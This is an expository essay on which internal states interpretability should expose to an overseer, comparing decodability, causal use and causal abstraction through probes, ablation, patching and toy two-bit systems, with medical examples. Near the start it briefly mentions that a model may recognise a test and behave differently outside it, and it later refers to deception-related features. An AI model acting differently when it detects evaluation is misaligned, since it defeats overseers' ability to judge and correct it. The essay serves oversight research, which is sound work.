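# Which internal states of an AI model interpretability should reveal

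## The question and the tools used to look inside a model

Interpretability is the study of how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, continues a text by carrying out a long series of arithmetic steps. Its developers design the training procedure, but nobody specifies in advance what the trained model will compute. Anyone who has the model's parameters can still record every number it produces along the way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with the biological brain, which researchers cannot access so readily.

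As the survey explains, two models can give identical answers on a test while computing them differently, one by a method that holds up on new cases and the other by a shortcut that does not. A model may also recognise the signs of a test and behave differently outside it. An overseer, the person or system that relies on interpretability to judge a model's conduct, therefore needs more than the outputs. But a large model has far more internal states than anyone can inspect, and most of them make no difference to the judgement, so there has to be a way to choose which ones the methods must expose.

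### One answer to a medical question

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. She was 32 and thirty weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and it answered visual disturbances. This is sensible because the findings suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and disturbed vision is one of its warning signs.

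The researchers found activity inside the model that normally accompanies the word "preeclampsia", even though the word appears nowhere in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed most to this activity, followed by the blood pressure and then the other symptoms. They also found activity for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When they suppressed the preeclampsia activity, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the rival diagnosis.

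Lindsey and colleagues warn that this account is partial. Many other medical concepts were active at the same time, and a good number of them had no obvious connection to the diagnosis. In a similar case about a sudden headache, the model's answer fitted bleeding around the brain, but the concept of meningitis was also active, even though meningitis was not a likely explanation. In another case, about a tired and breathless man of 45, the researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing two heart conditions against each other.

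An overseer at a hospital that wants to use such a model could ask for the leading diagnosis, the rival diagnoses, or the weight of each symptom. She could also ask whether the patient's sex or race affected the advice, or whether the model represented the prompt as an exam question. Thousands of descriptions of this one answer are available, and she has time for only a few. It helps to know what these descriptions describe before asking how she should choose among them.

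### Layers, the residual stream and features

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length $d$. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. The attention module moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "pain" can take in something from "gestation". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector already there. Researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, its value after layer $\ell$ is

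$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attention update}_k + \text{MLP update}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the original token. The stream works as a shared channel, since later layers can pick up whatever earlier layers have added. After the last layer the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

Activations are the numbers a model computes for a particular input, unlike parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next. An internal state is any value the model computes between input and output, but the term usually refers to the vector of activations at a given layer and token position. A model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,000 numbers produces 38.4 million numbers in the residual stream alone when it reads a 60-token prompt.

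A single one of these numbers seldom has a clear meaning. Researchers once hoped that individual neurons, the units inside the MLPs, would each respond to one concept. Some do, but many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which in the simplest account are directions in the space of activations. If $\phi$ is the direction for pregnancy, $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the state $h$ points in that direction, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should make the model more likely to write about pregnancy. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as a useful approximation that fails for some concepts. They are similarly careful about superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than its vectors have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

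Researchers can look for features without a list of concepts by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Lindsey and colleagues used a related network, with 30 million features across all layers, as a stand-in for the model's MLPs. Someone then looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "preeclampsia". The label is an interpretation and can be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes neurons and attention heads, which are parts of the architecture, from features, which are "hypotheses about variables used by the model". The word "representation" calls for the same caution, since it means an internal state that a researcher takes to stand for something, such as a fact, an object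 or a plan.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is the more direct tool when the overseer already knows what she is looking for. It is a small model trained to predict some property from another model's activations. A researcher runs the large model on many labelled inputs, saves the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer and position, and fits a classifier to the saved vectors. A linear probe predicts $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $g$ turns the result into, say, a probability.

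*MedProb* (2026) applies linear probes to models that answer questions about medical images, without changing the models. Probes on the smallest model, InternVL3-1B, reached an average accuracy of 79.32 per cent across three benchmarks, ahead of several models built for medicine. Probes also recovered correct answers that the same general-purpose models failed to give when prompted. These results show that the information is decodable, meaning that an outside observer can extract it, but they don't show whether the model's own behaviour depends on it.

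To get at dependence, researchers intervene: they change an internal state on purpose and see whether the behaviour changes. Ablation removes something. *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a study of how an image model represents distance, takes the direction $\hat{w}$ that a probe has found, scaled to length one, and subtracts it from every state:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

The vector loses only one of its 768 dimensions. Because any damage might disrupt a model, the procedure repeats the removal with ten random directions. There is reason to think that the probe's direction holds the distance information only if removing it does far more harm than removing the random ones.

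Patching replaces a state with one from another run of the model. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, give a worked example that matters to a hospital. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to write short descriptions of patients with particular diseases. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 98 per cent of the invented patients were women, and for multiple sclerosis 94 per cent; the real shares in American studies are about 64 and 76 per cent. The team then ran the sentence "The patient is Male", saved the MLP activations at the word "Male", and pasted them into the run that was producing a patient description, trying one layer and one token at a time. They scored each attempt by

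$$\frac{p_*(\text{Male}) - p(\text{Male})}{1 - p(\text{Male})},$$

where $p$ is the probability of "Male" before the patch and $p_*$ the probability after it. A score of 1 means that the patch made "Male" certain.

The effect was concentrated at layer 18, on the last piece of the disease's name. Pasting in the activations at their original strength did not change the patient's gender, but pasting them in at double strength changed every patient to a man, and the text stayed fluent. Race was more spread out, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one. Ahsan and colleagues also removed gendered words from real hospital notes and supplied a gender by patching alone, and the model's judgements of depression risk shifted with it. Because changing the patient's gender required double strength, it is unclear how much the state affects the model's output at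 its ordinary strength. Still, a hospital would plausibly want to know about this state, and reading the notes would not reveal it.

### Why exposing everything is not yet an answer

A developer can easily expose everything a model computed on an input by listing all its activations, but the overseer would learn nothing from the list. For the pregnant patient, it would be a table of millions of numbers with no entry marked "preeclampsia". Anyone who can run the model already has this table and still needs a way to interpret it.

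Translating the table into features makes it readable, but it is still long. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. Some were related to racism, flattery, deception and power-seeking, but someone had to pick these out as interesting. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare the same difficulty for neurons to finding a needle in a haystack. The field has no generally accepted way to determine which neurons merit analysis, so there is no guarantee that a researcher has looked at the right ones. The translation is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to include "error nodes" for what their 30 million features did not capture, and they report satisfying insight for only about a quarter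 of the prompts they tried.

Asking for "everything" is also a problem in principle, because it doesn't specify which descriptions of the activations to supply. The activations on a given input are finite in number, but there are infinitely many ways to describe them, since any direction in the space, and any function of the vector, defines a quantity that somebody could report. Descriptions also differ in how detailed they are. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* works at the level of layers, and locates most of the processing of medical knowledge in Llama3.3-70B in the first half of the model. That may be useful to an engineer, but it is of little help to someone judging a single answer.

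Developers who build interpretability into a model from the start must also choose which internal states to reveal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires such a model to show the effect of removing each input token, break its output down into contributions from separate concepts, and retrieve the training examples that it treats as similar to the output. These requirements determine the form of an explanation, but not which concepts the hospital's overseer should look at.

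### Four tests for a standard

A standard, then, is a rule that says which internal states interpretability must reveal. Four tests help in comparing the proposals.

A standard has coverage if it includes every state that would change the overseer's verdict, such as whether a doctor can rely on an answer or whether a hospital should buy the system. This differs from explaining as much of the model's behaviour as possible, because the state that carries a patient's gender may account for very little of what a model writes and still determine whether the hospital accepts the model.

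A standard is economical if it leaves out enough to be workable. How much is workable depends on who is reading. An automated monitor can go through more than a physician can, but neither has unlimited time or can follow up every alarm.

A standard should also be definite enough to make clear whether a given state belongs in the report. "Reveal whatever is important" is too vague for this. In the headache case, the meningitis activity was present and connected to the answer but medically irrelevant. Two competent people applying a definite standard should agree on whether to report it.

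Finally, a standard is checkable if someone can tell whether a developer has met it. Omissions make this hard. An intervention can support the claim that the model represents preeclampsia, but showing that no other relevant state has been left out requires some knowledge of the states nobody has examined.

These demands conflict. The full table of activations does well on coverage, definiteness and checkability but badly on economy, while the model's final answer alone is very economical but covers none of the hidden states. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating interpretability findings: faithfulness of attribution, completeness, stability, causal validity and intelligibility to humans. These serve a different purpose from the demands above, because they grade a finding after someone has chosen what to study. According to the survey, a circuit, meaning a set of connected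 components that produces some behaviour, typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour. Whether the remainder matters depends on what the overseer has to decide.

The candidate standards are these:

- Interpretability should reveal whatever an outside observer can decode from the activations.
- It should reveal the information the model uses, in the sense that the model's behaviour causally depends on it.
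- It should reveal latent knowledge, which is what the model knows about the world but does not state in its output.
- It should reveal the model's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes.
- It should reveal the whole mechanism that leads from input to output.
- It should reveal the states on a chosen list of those relevant to safety, such as an intention to deceive.
- It should reveal the states to which the system has self-access, meaning those available to its own reasoning, control or report.

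## Information that can be decoded and information the model uses

Under the first candidate standard, developers would reveal whatever an outside observer can decode. This fits a long-standing research practice. Barez and colleagues describe work that flourished between 2016 and 2019, in which researchers trained probes to predict properties such as syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length, and catalogued many kinds of information present in activations. By this standard, a property belongs in the report if some probe can predict it from the internal states more accurately than guessing based on how common the property is.

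That rule is too permissive because the model may ignore the information that the probe finds, or the probe may do the computing itself. A system with only two bits can show both problems.

### Two bits and a probe

Suppose the whole hidden state of a small system is the pair $h = (a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The system outputs $a$.

A probe for $b$ only has to copy the second number to be right every time. Changing $b$ to $1-b$ while keeping $a$ fixed leaves the output the same in all four possible states, whereas changing only $a$ changes the output in all four. An observer can therefore decode both bits perfectly, even though only $a$ affects the output. Trained models show the same pattern. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which probes found features that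 a model did not use for its task.

The other fault appears with a property that neither bit carries alone. The exclusive or, written $a \oplus b$, is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. A linear threshold probe predicts 1 when $w_1 a + w_2 b + c > 0$. To be right in every state, it would need $w_1 + c > 0$ and $w_2 + c > 0$ where the bits differ, and $c \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0$ where they agree. Adding the first pair of conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$, and adding the second pair gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$. No choice of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ satisfies both. The probe can be right in at most three of the four states, for example by predicting 1 whenever at least one bit is 1, which is wrong only at $(1,1)$.

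Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, extracts 0 bits of information about $a \oplus b$ from $h$. It outputs a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Neither $a$ nor $b$ alone has any bearing on $a \oplus b$, so moving from zero weights to a small weight on either bit doesn't reduce the loss. Because the loss function is convex, larger weights don't reduce it either. The best logistic probe therefore gives probability one half in every state, and its average loss is 1 bit, the same as without access to $h$.

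A probe with one hidden layer can extract the full 1 bit of information about $a \oplus b$. If its hidden units are $u = \max(0,\, a+b)$ and $v = \max(0,\, a+b-1)$, then $u - 2v$ equals $a \oplus b$ in all four states, and large enough output weights bring the probe's probability for the right answer as close to 1 as desired. But the probe is making the comparison, because the system still copies $a$ to the output and never compares the two bits.

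Two bits have 16 possible yes-or-no properties, and ten bits have $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits. A flexible enough probe can decode every one of them. The same problem arises in language models. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives different hidden states to different inputs, if one ignores rounding, and they cite evidence that this nearly holds in practice. In principle, the hidden state therefore contains the whole prompt, and an unlimited probe could decode anything that can be worked out from the prompt, even if the model never computes it.

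### What a limited observer can extract

An obvious fix is to limit what the probe can compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) formalized this idea in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's information theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to an observer who cannot break the cipher.

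Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer is able to use. Let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that the predictor $f$ gives to the value $y$ after seeing $x$, and $f[\varnothing](y)$ the probability it gives without seeing $x$. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any allowed predictor can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\right].$$

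The $\mathcal{V}$-information from $X$ to $Y$ is the difference that seeing $X$ makes:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The set $\mathcal{V}$ must allow the observer to ignore $x$, which keeps the quantity from going below zero. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. In the two-bit system, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to a \oplus b)$ varies with the observer, even though the question and the hidden state stay the same. It is 0 for logistic probes, about 0.31 for threshold probes whose confidence can be set separately on each side of the line, and 1 for probes with a hidden layer.

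Unlike Shannon information, $\mathcal{V}$-information can grow through computation. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but it makes the contents available to an ordinary reader. Similarly, a late layer of a network can't contain more information about the prompt than the prompt itself does, but it may put a fact into a form that a linear probe can decode. Conversely, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, a representation that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear way may have high total information about it but little usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information, which applies to single cases and is negative when the observer would have predicted better by ignoring the input. This measure is useful to an overseer looking at one patient's answer, because a probe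 that does well on average can still mislead her about that patient.

This makes decodability a definite quantity once someone has chosen $\mathcal{V}$, but it does not determine which $\mathcal{V}$ to choose. "Usable" here means usable by the observer. In the two-bit system, a linear probe can extract the full 1 bit of $\mathcal{V}$-information about $b$, even though the system does not use $b$.

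A narrow choice of $\mathcal{V}$ has a drawback too, because it can miss directions that strongly influence what the model writes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares the logit lens with steering on tasks such as naming a country's capital. The logit lens takes a state from an earlier layer and applies the model's own final step, which converts a vector into words, so it is a very restricted kind of decoding. Steering adds a vector to the state to push the model towards performing the task. The researchers expected to find cases where the lens would reveal the answer and steering would fail. Across 72 combinations of task and model, they found 3 such cases and 10 of the opposite kind, in which steering worked but the lens didn't reveal the answer. An overseer who relied on the lens alone would have missed the directions that worked in those 10 cases.

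### Control tasks and what became of them

Others accepted that probes would vary in power and looked for a way to tell how much of a score the probe had earned by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed to train the same probe twice. One run uses the real labels, say parts of speech. The other uses a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. No grammar connects these labels, so a probe that does well on them has presumably memorised them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

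$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at identifying parts of speech, with similar accuracy. Multi-layer probes were more accurate at the harder task of finding which words in a sentence depend on which, and Hewitt and Liang could redesign them to be more selective with a fairly small loss of accuracy.

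Within a year, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offered an alternative, which measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that has to memorise needs a long message even if its final accuracy is high. Voita and Titov report that, unlike selectivity, their measure doesn't require tuning the probe's settings.

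*Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tested a probing method based on prompts, raised a more basic objection. The method scored 74.48 per cent on the control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This small gap made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other experiments conflicted with that ranking. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the representation cannot contain random labels. But the random label depends only on the word, so a state that encodes the word's identity also determines its label. High control accuracy may therefore reflect information in the state rather than the probe's memorization of labels.

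Researchers still use control tasks to rule out specific alternative explanations for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a written chain of reasoning will help a model recover when researchers patch them in. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so position can't fully explain their results. But no control on the probe can establish that the model depends on what the probe found.

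### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had already been debating this distinction in brain decoding, where a researcher trains a classifier to predict what a person is looking at from patterns of brain activity recorded by a scanner. In 2016, Lee de-Wit and colleagues asked whether such experiments measure information in the brain. In Shannon's theory, a signal carries information to a receiver, and in a decoding experiment the receiver is the experimenter, who can combine measurements from all over the visual cortex and analyze them with an algorithm. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether any other part of the brain receives the same pattern and responds to it.

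J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein made a related argument in 2019 against what they called the decoder's dictum, the assumption that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argued that a classifier can succeed using information that the brain never uses.

The usual defence was to allow only linear classifiers, because a downstream neuron could plausibly compute a weighted sum. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this a decent heuristic for what a later stage can easily read out, and note that some neuroscientists find arbitrary linear mappings too permissive while others find them needlessly restrictive. But the heuristic doesn't show whether a later stage actually reads the information. In the two-bit system, a later stage could easily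 read $b$, but none does. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein wanted researchers to connect decoded patterns to behaviour, for instance by checking whether a pattern's distance from the classifier's boundary predicts how quickly a person responds.

Researchers can set any activation in an AI model to any value, so they can test whether a later stage responds to a piece of information instead of inferring this from indirect signs.

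### Removing information to see whether the model needs it

The causal-use standard is the proposal that interpretability should reveal the information on which the model's behaviour depends. One way to write it down is to take a property $P$ and a set of inputs $D$, change what the internal state encodes about $P$, and measure the average difference $d$ in the output:

$$U_D(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[d\big(M(x),\; M(x;\, P \leftarrow p')\big)\right].$$

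$M(x)$ is the model's ordinary output, and $M(x;\, P \leftarrow p')$ is its output after the change. If $d$ is 1 when the output changes and 0 otherwise, the two-bit system has $U_D(a) = 1$ and $U_D(b) = 0$, so this measure distinguishes the two bits, which the decodability standard did not. In a real model, the hard part is changing only the information about $P$.

Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg introduced in 2021, does this by erasing the property. Suppose the property is part of speech. The researcher trains a linear classifier with weight matrix $W$ to predict it from the hidden state $h$. She then removes every direction that the classifier relied on:

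$$h' = (I - W^{+}W)\,h,$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. Other directions may still carry the property, so she trains a new classifier on $h'$, removes its directions too, and repeats until linear classifiers can do no better than guess the commonest label. The model then carries on from the erased state, and she records how much worse it predicts words. As in other ablations, she repeats the removal with random directions for comparison. Elazar and colleagues found that the accuracy with which a probe could decode a property was no guide to how much the model suffered from losing it. Probing papers had often treated the one as a sign of the other.

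Erasure can also mislead. If a model did use $a \oplus b$, a researcher using a linear classifier would find nothing to erase and wrongly conclude that the property was absent. Removing a direction also removes any other information that shares it, so a drop in the model's performance may come from losing that other information.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose a system's state is $(a, a, b)$ and its output is 1 when the first two numbers add up to at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Setting the first number to zero leaves the output equal to $a$, because the second copy is enough. A researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the system doesn't need $a$. Setting both copies to zero makes the output 0 for every input. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its subtitle that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. Training a new probe after the ablation shows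 whether a copy remains.

What to put in place of the erased information matters as well. A coordinate set to zero may produce a state that the model never reaches by itself, and its behaviour there need not resemble its usual behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction that governs which language a model writes in, leaves the average value in place and removes only the deviation from it:

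$$h' = h - \left((h - \mu)^\top d\right) d,$$

where $\mu$ is the average state and $d$ is the language direction.

### Causal abstraction

Erasing a property can show that the output depends on it, but not how the model uses it. Causal abstraction tests the more specific hypothesis that the model implements a particular algorithm. For example, people who learn to add two-digit numbers on paper compute a carry, which is 1 when the units digits add up to more than 9. Suppose a researcher thinks that a language model does the same. She tests this in four steps.

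1. She writes the algorithm as a graph of variables: the sum of the units, the sum of the tens, the carry, and the answer that depends on them.
2. She picks a base problem, 27 + 64, and a source problem, 18 + 11. The base has carry 1 and the source has carry 0. In the algorithm she keeps everything from the base except the carry, which she takes from the source. The algorithm now gives 81 instead of 91.
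3. She runs the model on both problems and makes the matching change inside it. An alignment map $T$ re-describes each hidden state in new coordinates, one of which is supposed to hold the carry. She swaps that coordinate, applies the inverse map $T^{-1}$ to return to the model's own coordinates, and lets the model finish.
4. She checks whether the model now answers 81. The share of such swaps on which model and algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

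The map $T$ is necessary because a variable seldom has its own set of neurons. In distributed alignment search, the researcher trains $T$ to make the swaps succeed and then tests it on new pairs. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that determines whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example two matching shapes and two matching faces. Psychologists had proposed that a solver first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. The experimenters could not find these intermediate answers in any set of neurons, but they did find them once $T$ could rotate the space.

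Geiger and colleagues draw on the philosophy of representation to say when a state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The decodability standard covers only the first requirement. Causal abstraction is meant to provide evidence for the second, because the swap changes behaviour exactly as the algorithm predicts.

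### Why unrestricted mappings prove too much

The problem is that we can choose $T$ freely. The earlier system holds $(a, b)$ and outputs $a$. A roundabout algorithm could compute $v = a \oplus b$ and then output $v \oplus b$, which always equals $a$ because the two operations cancel. To test whether the system implements this algorithm, we can choose a $T$ that re-describes the state $(a, b)$ as $(a \oplus b,\; b)$. This loses no information, because $a$ can always be recovered.

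When the base is $(0,0)$ and the source is $(0,1)$, the algorithm has $v = 0$ on the base and $v = 1$ on the source, so after the swap it outputs $1 \oplus 0 = 1$. In the system, the base is $(0,0)$ in the new coordinates. The swap changes it to $(1,0)$, and the inverse map turns this into the ordinary state $(1,0)$, for which the system also outputs 1. The two outputs agree for all 16 pairs of base and source, so the roundabout algorithm scores 100 per cent even though the system only copies one bit.

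Sutter and colleagues prove that this is general. If $T$ may be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five conditions. The inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. At every layer, different inputs must have different hidden states, and every output must be reachable from some hidden state. The network must be large enough to lay out the algorithm's variables in order, and it must give the same answers as the algorithm in normal operation. Because the hidden states are distinct, $T$ can treat each input separately. It can then be chosen so that each swap leads to a hidden state that produces the desired output, since every output has such a state.

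Their experiments went beyond the theorem by testing networks that cannot do the task. In one experiment, the model is given a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and it must name the recipient. Of the Pythia language models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. But with a powerful nonlinear $T$, the proposed algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, which had learned nothing. On the task with two pairs of objects, alignment with random networks exceeded 80 per cent.

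The first defence is to restrict $T$ to linear maps, which excludes the roundabout algorithm above. From the base $(0,0)$, the sources $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ would each have to push the output above one half, while $(1,1)$ would have to leave it below. Under a linear map, the push from $(1,1)$ is the sum of the other two, so it would also take the output above one half. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps also became more successful during training, roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues have an intuition that this favours linear maps, but say they cannot justify it formally. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think that the model encodes the property linearly, and otherwise see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

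Geiger and colleagues reply differently, accepting the theorem and keeping the definition. They argue that if a mapping lets a researcher control the network exactly as the algorithm specifies, the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, however strange the mapping. But they add that some true claims of this kind explain little. People want explanations because they have seen only a sample of a system's behaviour and need to predict the rest, including its behaviour after further training. A mapping unrelated to how the system works is unlikely to help with that. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which causal variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as comparing prices given in an unfamiliar currency.

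This reply seems right for an overseer, who tests a model on a few hundred cases and then has to decide about the next patient. It also has some support from the other side of the dispute, since Sutter and colleagues found that a map trained on one set of names had low accuracy on new names. The test inputs do have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters, because the maps for random networks had passed on new examples of the same kind. Even a mapping that generalises may not show where in the network each variable is represented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish this location, which someone who wants to monitor the carry, or a diagnosis, needs to know.

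### Linear maps can mislead as well

Linearity is not enough, because even an invertible linear map can make an unused bit appear to control the output. Suppose the output is $a$ and $b$ is unused, and let $T$ map $(a, b)$ to $(b,\; b - a)$. Take the base $(0,0)$ and the source $(0,1)$, which differ only in $b$. In the new coordinates the base is $(0,0)$, and swapping in the source's value of $b$ gives $(1,0)$. Solving $b = 1$ and $b - a = 0$ gives $a = 1$, so the output changes from 0 to 1. This happens because the swap holds $b - a$ fixed, so changing $b$ also changes $a$.

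Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this happens in language models. They begin with a thought experiment in which a model of English is given one extra neuron that registers the grammatical gender of the subject. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot change the model's behaviour. Yet a linear map can tie it to the direction that makes verbs singular or plural, and then swapping a man for a woman in the sentence appears to turn "is" into "are". They call the result a parasite feature, in which the map joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output.

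They then found such features without adding any neurons. In Pythia-1b, they trained a map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, under which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. No competent speaker has such a rule, and there is no reason to think the model does. The carry in addition was a less obvious case, because an established benchmark lists it as a variable that a model might plausibly compute. Rotations fail to find it in Llama 3.1 8B, but the more flexible map found something that behaved like a carry under swaps. In a plot of the two dimensions involved, the direction that separated problems with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. In a genuine case, the agreement of verbs with singular and plural subjects, the two directions could be aligned.

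They also removed the two dimensions from the model. Its accuracy at addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. The drop is slightly larger than for random pairs, and other parts of a model can sometimes make up for a loss, so the result doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the two dimensions. But it shows that a state can pass the swapping test while contributing almost nothing that the model needs. Anyone who claims that a model uses some information should therefore report the effect of removing it as well as the effect of swapping it.

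### Decodability against the four tests

The main attraction of the decodability standard is that, with a strong enough probe, it covers everything the internal states contain, including information that never reaches the output. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed blocks of activations into short codes and measured how much information the codes shared. They found that the hidden states retained information about correct continuations that the model did not produce, to a degree that varied with task difficulty and model quality. A hospital would want to know about a sound alternative diagnosis that was in some sense available to the model. But shared information alone can't show whether the model evaluated the alternative, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat their measure as a direct measure of planning.

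The standard fails on economy because a list of $2^{1024}$ properties is far too long. Narrowing the probe shortens the list but loses coverage, as happened with the logit lens in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Narrowing also doesn't select for what the overseer needs to know, since a linear probe can detect a patient's age or the number of commas in her notes as readily as a dangerous misdiagnosis.

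Once the parties have agreed in writing on a family of probes, a set of inputs and a minimum number of bits, two people should reach the same verdict on whether a property is decodable. The choice of probes matters because a linear probe recovers 0 bits of $a \oplus b$, while a probe with one hidden layer recovers 1. A developer who claims that a property is decodable can share the probe for others to run on new data. Claims that a property isn't decodable are harder to check, because the developer can show only that the probes tried so far have failed.

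### Causal use against the four tests

The causal-use standard excludes $b$ and the commas, if nothing depends on them, but it still leaves a great deal. To write a grammatical sentence about a patient, a model has to track whether the subject is singular or plural, which quotation marks and brackets are open, and which pronoun refers to whom. Barez and colleagues recall that some of the first interpretable neurons found in language networks tracked quotes, brackets and line length. Experiments confirm that models use this kind of information. In Pythia-1b, a rotation is enough to locate grammatical number, and swapping it changes the verb. In almost any answer, states like these will far outnumber those that bear on the diagnosis. Ranking states by the size of their effect won't separate the two groups, because changing a subject's number can completely change the next word, while a slight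 lean towards the wrong diagnosis hardly changes it.

Limited test coverage is a more serious problem. $U_D(P)$ depends on the inputs in $D$, and information that doesn't affect the output on any of them counts as unused. Add a third bit $t$ to the two-bit system and let the output be $a$ when $t = 0$ and $b$ when $t = 1$. If every test has $t = 0$, then $U_D(b) = 0$, and an accurate report by the causal-use standard leaves out $b$, even though $b$ determines the output whenever $t = 1$. A medical model might likewise represent a patient's insurance status but use it only when the prompt mentions the cost of treatment, which no test case does. Researchers could discover this by setting $t$ to 1 inside the model, but only if they already suspected that something like $t$ existed.

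One could widen the standard to include information that the model would use on some possible input. This would cover the information that the narrower standard misses, but it would also let in much of what the standard was supposed to keep out, because some prompt can make a capable model use almost anything it has encoded. For example, a model asked how many commas the notes contain would use information about the commas. The definitions of knowledge and belief that appeal to use face the same choice between actual and possible inputs.

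To make a claim about use definite, the developer has to specify the inputs, the outputs that count, the size of effect that matters, and the permitted interventions. The permitted interventions are the least settled of these, since a linear change of coordinates was enough to make $b$ look like a cause. A claim that the model uses some information can be checked fairly well if the developer shows that the effect carries over to new kinds of input, that the same procedure fails on a randomly initialised model, and that removing the information does more harm than removing random directions. A claim that the model does not use something is much weaker, because the researcher may have erased only one of two copies, looked for a linear trace of something the model encodes in another way, or never tried the prompt on which it matters.

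## What the model knows

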